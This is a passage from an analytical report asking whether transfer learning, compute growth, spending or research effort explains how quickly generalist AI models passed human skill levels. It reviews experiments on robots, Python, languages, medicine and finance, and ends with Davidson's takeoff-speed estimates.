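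The Open X-Embodiment project tested transfer between robots in 2023. Google DeepMind and more than 20 other institutions pooled over a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot, most of them arms. They trained one control model, RT-1-X, on a mixture of the recordings and compared it with the models each laboratory had developed for its own robot. In laboratories with little data, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average. In laboratories with a large collection, it did no better than a model trained on that robot alone, and only a much larger model, RT-2-X, gained from the mixture.

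RT-2-X also provided more direct evidence of positive transfer between robots with different bodies. When controlling one robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, it succeeded about three times as often as the same model trained without the other robots' data. It lost much of that advantage when the researchers removed the recordings containing those skills. However, the robots mostly did short tasks on tables, and the gain was largest where data was scarcest, which fits the idea that transfer gives a head start.

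By 2025 the same approach had reached real homes. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on recordings from its mobile robots in about 100 places, along with data from other robots and the web. It then had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots could often do much of the work, but they made many mistakes. The model did worse when the company left out the data from other robots. Stanford HAI reports that the company's later model, π0.6, can control different robots to fold laundry without retraining for each, but still considers this kind of technology to be at the research stage.

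Both leading teams in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge built on π0.5. The runner-up's report, *Openpi Comet* (2025), found that more pretraining and more training on the chores themselves both improved results. The winners returned in 2026 with one model for all 100 chores, having previously used four models for 50. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains that they gave each new chore a starting point averaged from similar old ones, so freezing fruit started from freezing pies and putting food in the fridge. Their average share of goals met on the original 50 chores rose from 26% to 37%, so doubling the number of chores evidently did not ruin the old skills. But they also trained the model for much longer and did not run a version without the averaged starting points, so the contribution of transfer is unknown.

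Using one model for many chores can also hurt performance. Seventeen of the 100 chores begin in the same kitchen, where the robot sees nearly the same thing but has to act differently for each. He and colleagues started with a single model for everything, which completed 21.3% of chores. They then trained small add-ons for groups of five or six chores, separating those that started in the same room, and success rose to 26.9%. The add-ons also brought extra training and data, so less confusion between chores may explain only part of the improvement.

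### A language model at the controls

These robot models are pretrained specialists, because their developers train them at length on the chores they will face. A purer test of generality is to let a general-purpose model operate the robot through software tools. Larchenko and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra tools for looking around and moving, and let it practise on training versions of the chores. On 14 chores, Astra met 64% of the goals on average, compared with 11% for the team's own robot model. The team chose those 14 because Astra did better on them, so the result doesn't show how the two models compare on the other 86 chores.

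Another group, He and colleagues, tried Astra on all 100 chores, using notes prepared from the human demonstrations. They report that it completed 37%, close to the 41.2% completed by their own specially trained system. Astra had one attempt per chore, so chance alone could move its score by nine or ten points, and the group marked its own results. A smaller general model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, met 44.5% of the goals on ten of the 2025 chores, but a person had written out a procedure for each chore (*RoboHarness*, 2026).

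Astra's result is the best evidence in this area that broad training can make up for missing robot data. Astra needed the notes, and OpenAI may have included simulated robots in its training, but a model built mainly for other work performed nearly as well as a system trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The slow progress of earlier robots is therefore only weak evidence against generalists, because until recently no general model was good enough to try. The remaining handicap is speed. Astra took over 400 minutes per chore, including preparation, for work that takes a human operator about six. This delay matters less in a simulator, which can pause while the model computes, than in a real kitchen, where food on the stove keeps cooking.

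## Direct tests of transfer

Crossing times measure how fast generalists improved but don't identify the cause. A direct test compares copies of one system given different pretraining, as AlphaCode's developers did. Other researchers have run similar experiments on Python code, human languages, medical scans and heart recordings.

### How much data is pretraining worth?

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested how much training on ordinary text first helps a model learn to write Python. They trained three groups of models of many sizes. One group started on Python from random settings, another trained first on text from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and the third trained first on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The researchers varied the amount of Python and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts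 what comes next.

They expressed the benefit of pretraining in characters of Python. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after training on 1 million characters of Python, while a model of the same size that starts from nothing needs 51 million. Pretraining was then worth 50 million characters, which they call the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, their results fitted a simple formula:

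effective data transferred = *k* × *D*^α × *N*^β

*D* is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and *N* is the number of parameters in the model. For transfer from text to Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, *N*^β is about 774 and *D*^α is about 9.7. Multiplying these together and then by 19,000 gives 142 million characters. By this estimate, having read ordinary text was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw. The paper's graph shows a ratio nearer 1,000 for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single result.

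| Settings in the model | Python available (characters) | Value of pretraining (characters of Python) | Value ÷ Python available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 216 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |

When the amount of Python increases tenfold, the value of pretraining increases by only about 50%, so pretraining matters much less relative to the Python. If the same pattern holds for skills that people compete at, transfer should shorten the early part of a crossing the most. By the time a system nears the top of the human range, it has usually trained a lot on the task, so pretraining adds proportionally little.

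When Python training data was scarce, models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size, while pretrained models kept getting better. Transfer therefore made larger models worthwhile for a task with little data. This makes it hard to credit a generalist's speed entirely to either transfer or computing power, because on such tasks the extra computing power would have achieved little without transfer.

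Pretraining on a mix of text and code in languages other than Python helped more than pretraining on text alone. By the formula, the mix would be worth about 545 million characters to the small model in the first row, nearly four times as much as text. Hernandez and colleagues were still surprised that other programming languages didn't help more, and concluded that training on Python itself was far better where enough of it existed.

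Ordinary web text contains some Python, which could have made the transfer look larger than it was. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount that would have explained the results without any transfer. If Python already in the text had been responsible, this addition should have doubled the apparent benefit. The benefit instead rose 4.5-fold, so the original text probably contained much less Python than that, and most of the original benefit was probably transfer.

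### The transfer gap

The formula describes one target skill and doesn't include the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested five kinds of data and varied how long the model had trained beforehand. He took saved copies from 15 stages in the training of one language model, fine-tuned each on small samples, and fitted this formula:

loss = (*A* × *p*^−*a* + *G*) × *f*^−*b* + *E*

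Here *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of task data and *E* is the loss that no training can remove. As *p* grows, the term containing it shrinks towards zero and leaves *G*, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. More pretraining of the same kind can't close this gap, so further improvement has to come from task data.

The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. The difference makes sense because a model can learn mathematical notation from older papers but can't have read about the invented people. Even with unlimited pretraining, halving the avoidable loss on the biographies would take roughly 280 times as much task data.

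The gap can be small even when pretraining didn't teach the model what it needed. For a cat's genome it was only 0.55, although DNA has little in common with English. Barnett attributes this to the model finding few patterns in the genome, which left little for more data to improve.

Barnett suggests that measuring these gaps could help predict how hard it will be to automate fields with little data, such as robotics. Robot experiments already fit the general pattern, since recordings from other robots helped laboratories with few of their own and did little for those with many. But Barnett's experiments were small, and he didn't test how the gap changes with model size.

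Studies in other fields also find that pretraining helps. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that, on several image tasks, results depended most on the amount of pretraining data and least on the amount of fine-tuning data. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compared models of twelve sizes on simulated sprays of particles. Pretraining that included hypothetical particles beyond current theory improved results at every size, and larger models gained more, as they had with Python.

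Most of these studies measure loss, and it is hard to predict test scores from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores followed a predictable straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. We therefore can't infer from a 475-fold gain in effective data how many years transfer would take off a crossing of the human range.

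### When pretraining stops helping

Pretraining can even hurt performance when there is plenty of task data. In the Python experiments, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better on large collections of code when trained from scratch. Pretrained models of that size never caught up, however much Python they were trained on. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest a parallel in sport, where people who train from a young age have less chance to develop bad habits. But they had done little to adjust the training for such cases, and thought that large models might behave differently.

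A later study of human languages found a similar reversal in models with 2 billion parameters. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model from scratch on each of eight languages and compared each one with a model that had already learned hundreds of languages. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers don't know why this took longer in some languages than in others.

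Most tasks can't supply anywhere near 144 billion tokens of data. No dataset of that size exists for rare diagnoses or kitchen chores, for example, so a pretrained model should keep its advantage there. AlphaZero, however, had unlimited practice games, so we would expect from these experiments that it could succeed without transfer.

Too much pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of a small language model, OLMo-1B, from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but 2 to 3% worse on several tests afterwards. It ended up no better than a copy pretrained on half as much text.

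To find the cause, they trained much smaller models and added random noise to their settings. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the settings, and past a certain point the damage from these changes outweighs the benefit of more pretraining. This is almost the opposite of ossification, where a model fails to absorb new material. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise finds that overtrained models learn new features readily but forget old ones.

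The harm seems at least partly avoidable. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changes to pretraining that make a model less sensitive to later adjustments. A loss of 2 or 3% in a small model doesn't show that the leading generalists would be better off with less pretraining.

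### Medicine and finance

The experiments so far compare copies of the same model, but companies and their customers usually choose between a leading general model and a product made for their field.

The best-known contest of this kind is in medicine. Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They used a procedure called Medprompt:

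1. For each exam question, a search finds the most similar questions in MedQA's training set and shows them to GPT-4 as examples.
2. Each example comes with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times with the options in a different order, and the most frequent answer wins.

This result, which many people took as a victory for general models, shows that a strong general model could beat a fine-tuned one without fine-tuning of its own. But with a plain prompt GPT-4 scored only about 82%, less than Med-PaLM 2, and the examples that helped it came from the same source as the test. The two systems also came from different companies and were based on different general models. GPT-4 had presumably read plenty of medical text, so the result doesn't show how much of its medical knowledge came from reading about other subjects.

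A fairer test compares each medical model with the general model its developers started from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the language models were given three worked examples, the medical version was clearly better in about 12% of comparisons, clearly worse in 38%, and not reliably different in the rest. Extra medical training therefore often did not improve the general model's performance on exam questions.

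The success of Neuro-VL seems to contradict this, but that model learned from private hospital scans. Textbooks and medical papers are widely available, so a general model has already been trained on much of what a medical exam covers. If this explanation is right, a general model's advantage depends on how much of a field's knowledge is public.

The evidence from finance is similar. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half its training text came from Bloomberg's archive of financial documents and the rest from general sources. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with general models. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. But GPT-4 was still behind systems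 trained specifically to pick out the names of people and companies in financial documents.

GPT-4 was newer and almost certainly much larger, so its lead on the calculations may be due more to its size than to the variety of its training. A model the same size as Bloomberg's, trained only on general text for the same number of steps, would separate the two explanations, but Bloomberg didn't publish one. General models also still trailed on some tests at the time. ChatGPT was 20% behind the best systems on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, according to a result cited in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

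### Specialised models with large-scale pretraining

Pretraining is less impressive in some fields where developers have copied the approach without using general text. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) covers genomics, satellite images and time series (measurements repeated over time, such as electricity use). In each field, researchers had pretrained large models on a great deal of unlabelled data of that type. These models struggled to beat much simpler ones that Xu's team trained on the task data alone, with carefully tuned designs.

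The simple models matched or beat the pretrained ones in all three fields. For images and genomes, a slightly modified standard neural network was enough. For time series, a well-tuned linear formula that predicts the next value from earlier ones did about as well as the large models. Earlier studies had overstated the benefit of pretraining because they compared it with weak alternatives.

This shows that large-scale pretraining isn't enough to produce useful transfer, but it doesn't count against generalist models, because the large models were themselves specialised. It seems to matter more whether the pretraining data contains something the task needs and whether the task already has enough data of its own.

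Recent work on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, is a good test because it separates these influences. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* that a model with 3.8 million parameters had matched or beaten pretrained models more than 20 times its size. They then trained over 120 models on up to 2.3 million recordings, varying the network's design and the pretraining method.

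One method trained the model to recognise six conditions that experts had labelled. The other trained it on the recordings themselves, for example by having it fill in missing heartbeats. On medical tasks outside the pretraining, the second method made up to 16 times better use of additional data. A model that learns six labels can ignore anything in the recording that doesn't help to tell them apart, but a new diagnosis may depend on the information it ignores.

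Network design also mattered. Networks that detect local patterns, like those used for photographs, generally did better than transformers, the design behind language models. Transformers overtook them only at very large sizes. So a small specialised model can beat a big pretrained one if its design suits the data. When a comparison changes both the design and the pretraining, we can't tell which caused the difference in performance.

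### Negative transfer

A generalist has to learn many things at once, and some of them may interfere with others. Longpre and colleagues measured this most thoroughly, with 774 training runs on human languages. They trained a model on two languages in equal parts and counted how much text it needed to match a model trained on only one of them. If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model should need twice as much text in total. It needs less than that if the second language helps and more if it interferes.

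Related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, often helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average pair showed interference even when both languages used the same script, and more interference when the scripts differed. Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with all the other languages. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any one pair's score.

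Transfer also depended on direction. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much help it got in return. Transfer between other subjects could also be lopsided. For example, training on mathematics might make a model much better at chemistry, even if training on chemistry did nothing for its mathematics.

Larger models have less interference because they have more capacity. According to a formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their results, a model needs to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text to learn four times as many languages without getting worse at any. That is 32% less text per language, which is clear evidence of positive transfer. But training takes 3.84 times as much computation. Training four separate models for four equal groups of languages would take 4 times as much, so combining them saves only 4%.

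This near-balance makes a generalist practical for a company, but not much cheaper to train. If other subjects behave like languages, a generalist could learn hundreds of skills for about what it would cost to learn them separately, and cheaper learning could not explain most of its speed on any one of them. That assumption is quite uncertain. Languages may compete for space in a model more than mathematics and physics do, but transfer between languages should be easier because their speakers describe much the same world.

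Developers can reduce interference by choosing training data carefully. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) divided a fixed training budget among different kinds of medical scan, using measurements of how much each kind helped with the others. At one budget, the average loss was 0.045, compared with 0.080 for a plan that ignored transfer but was otherwise the same. The plan that used transfer put more of the budget into scans that gained little from the rest. These losses measure error in reconstructing scans, so they don't show whether the model also made better diagnoses.

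### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Much of the recent progress on written tests came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check the answers. If practice at these subjects also improves a model's legal or medical reasoning, transfer would explain much of how quickly generalists have passed experts.

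Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at other tasks. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of task, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general skills.

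The controlled part of this study is better evidence than its survey of publicly available models, because those models differ in many ways besides their mathematics training. The controlled results suggest that the training method matters as much as the subject. A model trained on its own attempts changes less than one trained to imitate existing solutions, so it loses less of its earlier ability.

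How far the benefit of reinforcement learning spreads depends on the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems from six areas. Training in other areas readily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data. Models needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that data. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly found large gains on tasks like those in training, but the gains could vanish on tasks that required a different kind of reasoning.

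It is also unclear how much models learn from the practice. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained one mathematical version of Qwen with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Its score on a standard set of problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. The training must have brought out skills that the model already had. Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to other subjects may likewise come from a general habit of working carefully, which a model would need to acquire only once.

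These experiments used fairly small models, and the leading companies don't publish similar experiments. The results support a moderate version of the transfer explanation, in which practising mathematics helps a model reason about subjects it has already read a lot about. That would fit both the jump in GPQA scores when reasoning models arrived and the weak effect of extra thinking on radiology, where models had seen too few scans.

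### The common factor in test scores

People often support the transfer explanation by observing that a model which does better on one test usually does better on others. Statisticians describe this with a common factor, a single number for each model that predicts much of the variation in scores. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people's scores on mental tests for over a century.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this pattern to compare models that took different tests. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*:

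expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability (*C*) equals a benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%. The slope (*s*) determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores. The method can compare two models that have taken none of the same tests, as long as other models link them, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other. This is useful when old tests have become saturated and new ones are too hard for old models.

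The index assumes a common factor, so its existence isn't evidence for one. Nor does a strong common factor show that transfer produced it. Suppose that training on mathematics improves only mathematics, and training on law improves only law. A company releases three models, each with more of both:

| Model | Mathematics training | Law training | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
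| First | 1 unit | 1 unit | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 2 units | 2 units | 50 | 50 |
| Third | 3 units | 3 units | 70 | 70 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated even though there is no transfer. They could look exactly the same if mathematics training did help with law. To tell the difference, the company would have to train a fourth model with three units of mathematics and only one of law. Without transfer, that model would score 30 in law, so a higher score would mean the mathematics had helped. Companies rarely release a model like that, because customers want one that is good at everything.

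Real scores also vary more between tests than a single number can show. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that there is no need to assume a hidden quantity called intelligence behind them. They point out that the models with the highest scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. This is fair, but people also vote for a pleasant style, so some disagreement between the two is to be expected.

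Chess is a stronger exception. GPT-5.5's rating is more than 900 points below GPT-5.1's, and a single ability that rises from one model to the next cannot explain that drop.

### Breadth built one field at a time

Uneven skills are to be expected if developers add many of them piece by piece, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes in *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*. He accepts that language models are much more general than earlier systems, which he credits to the first wave's training on the public web. But he notes that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to use simple websites reliably, or to write in styles that many editors could manage. People learn a wider range of things from far less text.

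If Ng is right, the development of a generalist model partly resembles dozens of specialised projects that share one network. Transfer could still shorten each project, since the team starts with a model that already reads, writes and programs. Ng thinks models do generalise to a limited degree, and he expects this to contribute to further progress.

Others argue that developers should stop trying to put everything into one model. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, say that a system with limited resources will do better at a task if it concentrates on it. They think an AI that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which became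 far more accurate than earlier methods by focusing on that one problem.

They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. This is a weak argument against the generalists that companies build, because nearly all possible problems are random and nobody wants to solve them, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Dhar and colleagues give a theoretical result that points the other way. When *n* tasks share an underlying structure, learning them together reduces a standard upper limit on a model's error on new examples by a factor of about √*n*. With 25 such tasks, the limit would be about five times lower.

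Both results depend on how closely the tasks are related, which only experiments can settle. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other and that unrelated ones may compete for the model's capacity. They also note that many large models now send each input to only some of their internal parts, so one model can contain several specialised ones. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that interference occurs but that a moderately larger model can compensate for it.

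Goldfeder and colleagues argue only that a protein-folding system should concentrate on proteins, not that we should return to hand-engineered systems like Deep Blue. They agree that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat those built on people's knowledge of a field. OpenAI's o3 beat the more specialised o1-ioi without using o1-ioi's hand-built strategy, but this isn't a counterexample to their argument, because o3 had also had a great deal of training on programming.

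Their preferred system would learn general knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise quickly, and they would judge it by how fast it learned new skills. In this report's terms, it would be a pretrained specialist that depends on transfer as much as any generalist does.

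## Computing power, money and human text as other explanations

Generalist models arrived while companies were spending far more on AI than anyone had before. If that spending alone could move models through the human range quickly, transfer learning might explain little of their speed, even if it works well in experiments. Language models also learn by imitating human writing, which might itself bring them to human level quickly.

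### The same distance at two speeds

If going from beginner to best human level on a task takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more calculation, then the crossing time depends only on how fast effective compute grows.

If effective compute doubles every two years, crossing the human range takes about 27 years. If training compute grows 5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the crossing takes about 3.4 years. The calculation doesn't include transfer, so a program that learned only one task would cross just as fast if its developers could add resources at the same rate.

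The rates in the fast case come from measurements of language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true rate is between 4-fold and 6-fold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted standard collections of text. It estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given score about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

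| What grows | Effective compute, growth per year | Years for a 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute doubles every two years | 1.4-fold | 27 |
| Training compute alone, 5-fold | 5-fold | 5.7 |
| Compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.4 |
| Both rates at the slow end | 7-fold | 4.7 |
| Both rates at the fast end | 32-fold | 2.7 |

The fast crossing stays under five years even if both rates are at the slow end. The 27-year estimate for the slow crossing is less certain because it assumes that compute doubled every two years. That is the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, and it leaves out better algorithms, which were responsible for perhaps half of the progress in chess. If algorithms helped as much as hardware, effective compute doubled every year and the slow crossing would take only 13 years. Ho and colleagues reviewed studies of other kinds of software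 and found that better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling compute every one or two years. The contrast between the two periods is therefore probably closer to 4 to 1 than to 8 to 1.

The calculation still applies to a generalist, even though it divides its training among many subjects. If physics stays at 2% of the training text while total compute grows 5-fold, the compute used for physics also grows 5-fold. The calculation is weaker for tasks with little data of their own, where extra compute soon stops helping unless the model can use what it has learned elsewhere.

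The example shows that faster growth in resources could cut the time needed to cross the human range from decades to a few years. It doesn't show that this happened, because the 10,000-fold range is an assumption, and so is applying the same range to both specialised and generalist systems.

A rough check suggests that generalists didn't cross the human range faster just because their computing power grew faster. If chess hardware doubled every two years, it improved more than 20-million-fold over the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the range. At 15-fold a year, effective compute grew only about 350-fold in the 26 months that generalists took to go from novice level to the top of programming contests. By this measure, the generalists' crossing also took far less growth in computation, as it would if transfer had given them less to learn. But chess programs used their computation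 to choose moves, and the 350-fold figure leaves out both the special training of reasoning models and the extra computation they use to answer. The two tasks may also differ greatly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to transfer.

### The role of money

Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these account for about the 5-fold annual growth in compute. If budgets and algorithms stayed the same, cheaper chips would take 23 years to produce a 10,000-fold rise, almost as long as in the slow case.

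If budgets stayed flat but algorithms still improved 3-fold a year, the crossing would take about six years. It may take longer, because algorithms seem to improve faster when there is more compute to use them with. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

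Much of the remaining gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues projected the trend to larger models and attributed 88% of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data, both of which matter more at large scale.

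The 5-fold and 3-fold growth rates are therefore not independent. A company that stopped increasing its budget would probably also get less from new algorithms, so money matters more than the simple calculation implies. The estimate for algorithms could itself be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting a bias in the data may reduce the total gain about tenfold. Spreading that reduction over 11 years would lower the yearly gain to about 2-fold and lengthen the fast crossing to four years.

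If money is the main cause, crossings should take longer once spending grows more slowly, and there are signs that this slowdown will come. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world has, partly because they started with a small share of the total. Within a few years, their growth may depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew only that fast, the crossing in our example would take 4.6 years.

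Developers have also been training models for longer, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that training runs of more than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile, and expects the leading models to reach this limit around 2027.

Companies could instead let models compute for longer on each question, but this is a more expensive way to improve because they pay for the extra computing every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training only once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that progress driven by compute will weaken substantially as developers come to rely on this method. It also notes that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

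If systems crossed the human range more slowly once budgets levelled off, that would not disprove transfer, because a generalist that benefits from transfer still needs compute. A better test would give a specialised system and a generalist the same growth in resources. The money explanation predicts that both would cross the range equally fast, while transfer predicts that the generalist would cross it faster, especially on tasks with little data. Nobody has run this test at the scale of the leading models. The closest specialised examples are AlphaZero and the ImageNet networks, which crossed quickly but had plenty of data.

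### A sudden rise in effort at Go

Part of the apparent speed may come from when people decide to try hard. A commenter on *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a forum post about the expense of running large models, asked how to estimate the time AI would take to cross the human range. The commenter wrote that, judging by Go, general AI would first match the average person, and then, years or even decades later, a new project would pass through the whole range in a few months. The commenter thought this couldn't be right.

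The person who replied was probably Paul Christiano, as another commenter attributes the cost estimate that seems to have prompted the question to "Paul". He first disputed the length of the range. Go took decades only if the range starts with people who don't play at all. If we ask instead how good people would be after extensive training, he guessed that the median person could become a fairly strong amateur. The distance from an unusually bad trained player to the best in the world would then be about ten stones. (In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the difference in strength.)

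He guessed that, around AlphaZero's size and strength, doubling a model's size was worth about one stone, so crossing the whole ten-stone range would take a model about 1,000 times as large. If training data grew in step with model size, training compute would have to grow a millionfold. This would take 40 years if effective compute doubled every two years, and about five years if it grew 15-fold a year. Go programs took over 30 years to cross a wider range, starting from beginner level, so either he overestimated the compute needed or better algorithms accounted for much of the progress.

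His second point was that the final leap mostly reflected a rapid increase in research effort. If developers radically increase the resources behind a program that plays like an average person, a rise to the level of the best human within a year wouldn't be very surprising. He would have been more surprised to see this with general AI, because by the time it approached the average human, companies would already be investing too much to increase their effort as quickly.

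The investment explanation predicts that AI will cross the human range fastest in fields that were neglected until a well-funded laboratory took an interest. Transfer learning gives no reason to expect this pattern. Go fits the prediction, since progress accelerated when DeepMind took up the game, and so does olympiad mathematics, where investment was low until shortly before AI systems won gold. Driving also fits, because progress has been slow in a field where companies have been working for two decades.

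Christiano's expectation about general AI is harder to judge. Spending on language models was already high by 2023, and the leading systems still kept improving rapidly on GPQA, programming and mathematics. But budgets also kept growing several-fold a year, so spending may not have reached the limit he had in mind.

### Davidson's gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated the "effective FLOP gap" between AI that could do 20% of people's work and AI that could do all of it, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic.) This gap covers a much broader range than a single task, but his best guess for its size is also 10,000-fold. He considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

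He reached this estimate by combining several kinds of evidence, which disagree widely:

| Evidence | Size of gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| What AI could already do, and the most that full automation might require | Under a billionfold |
| How AI systems improve with training compute | About 100,000-fold |
| How abilities vary with brain size in people and animals | About 100-fold |
| Practical difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
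| Whether some tasks need training over much longer periods of thought | Over 100,000-fold |

The second row rests partly on Davidson's judgement of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take 90,000 times as much compute. For the third row, he started with data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, and extrapolated that a brain ten times as large would add 120. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute.

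He converted the gap into years by dividing it by the growth rate, as in the example above. He assumed that human investment alone would increase effective compute about 3-fold a year on average, which would cross the gap in eight years. Allowing AI to speed up research reduced this to five years, and a simulation covering many combinations of assumptions gave a median of three. Growth of 15-fold a year would cross the same gap in 3.4 years without any help from AI. This is close to his median only by coincidence, because he assumed slower growth in spending and algorithms, which automated research offset.

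Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* also uses evidence from single fields. For example, the increase in compute a Go program needs to go from weak play to the best might indicate how much more compute AI needs to go from doing some work to doing all of it. He treats this as a low-end estimate.

One of his reviewers considered this a serious mistake. The unnamed reviewer argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the gap depends on the distance between the easiest and hardest economically useful tasks for AI, and that a range within one task hardly measures this distance. AI had already passed the best humans in some fields before it entered the human range in others.

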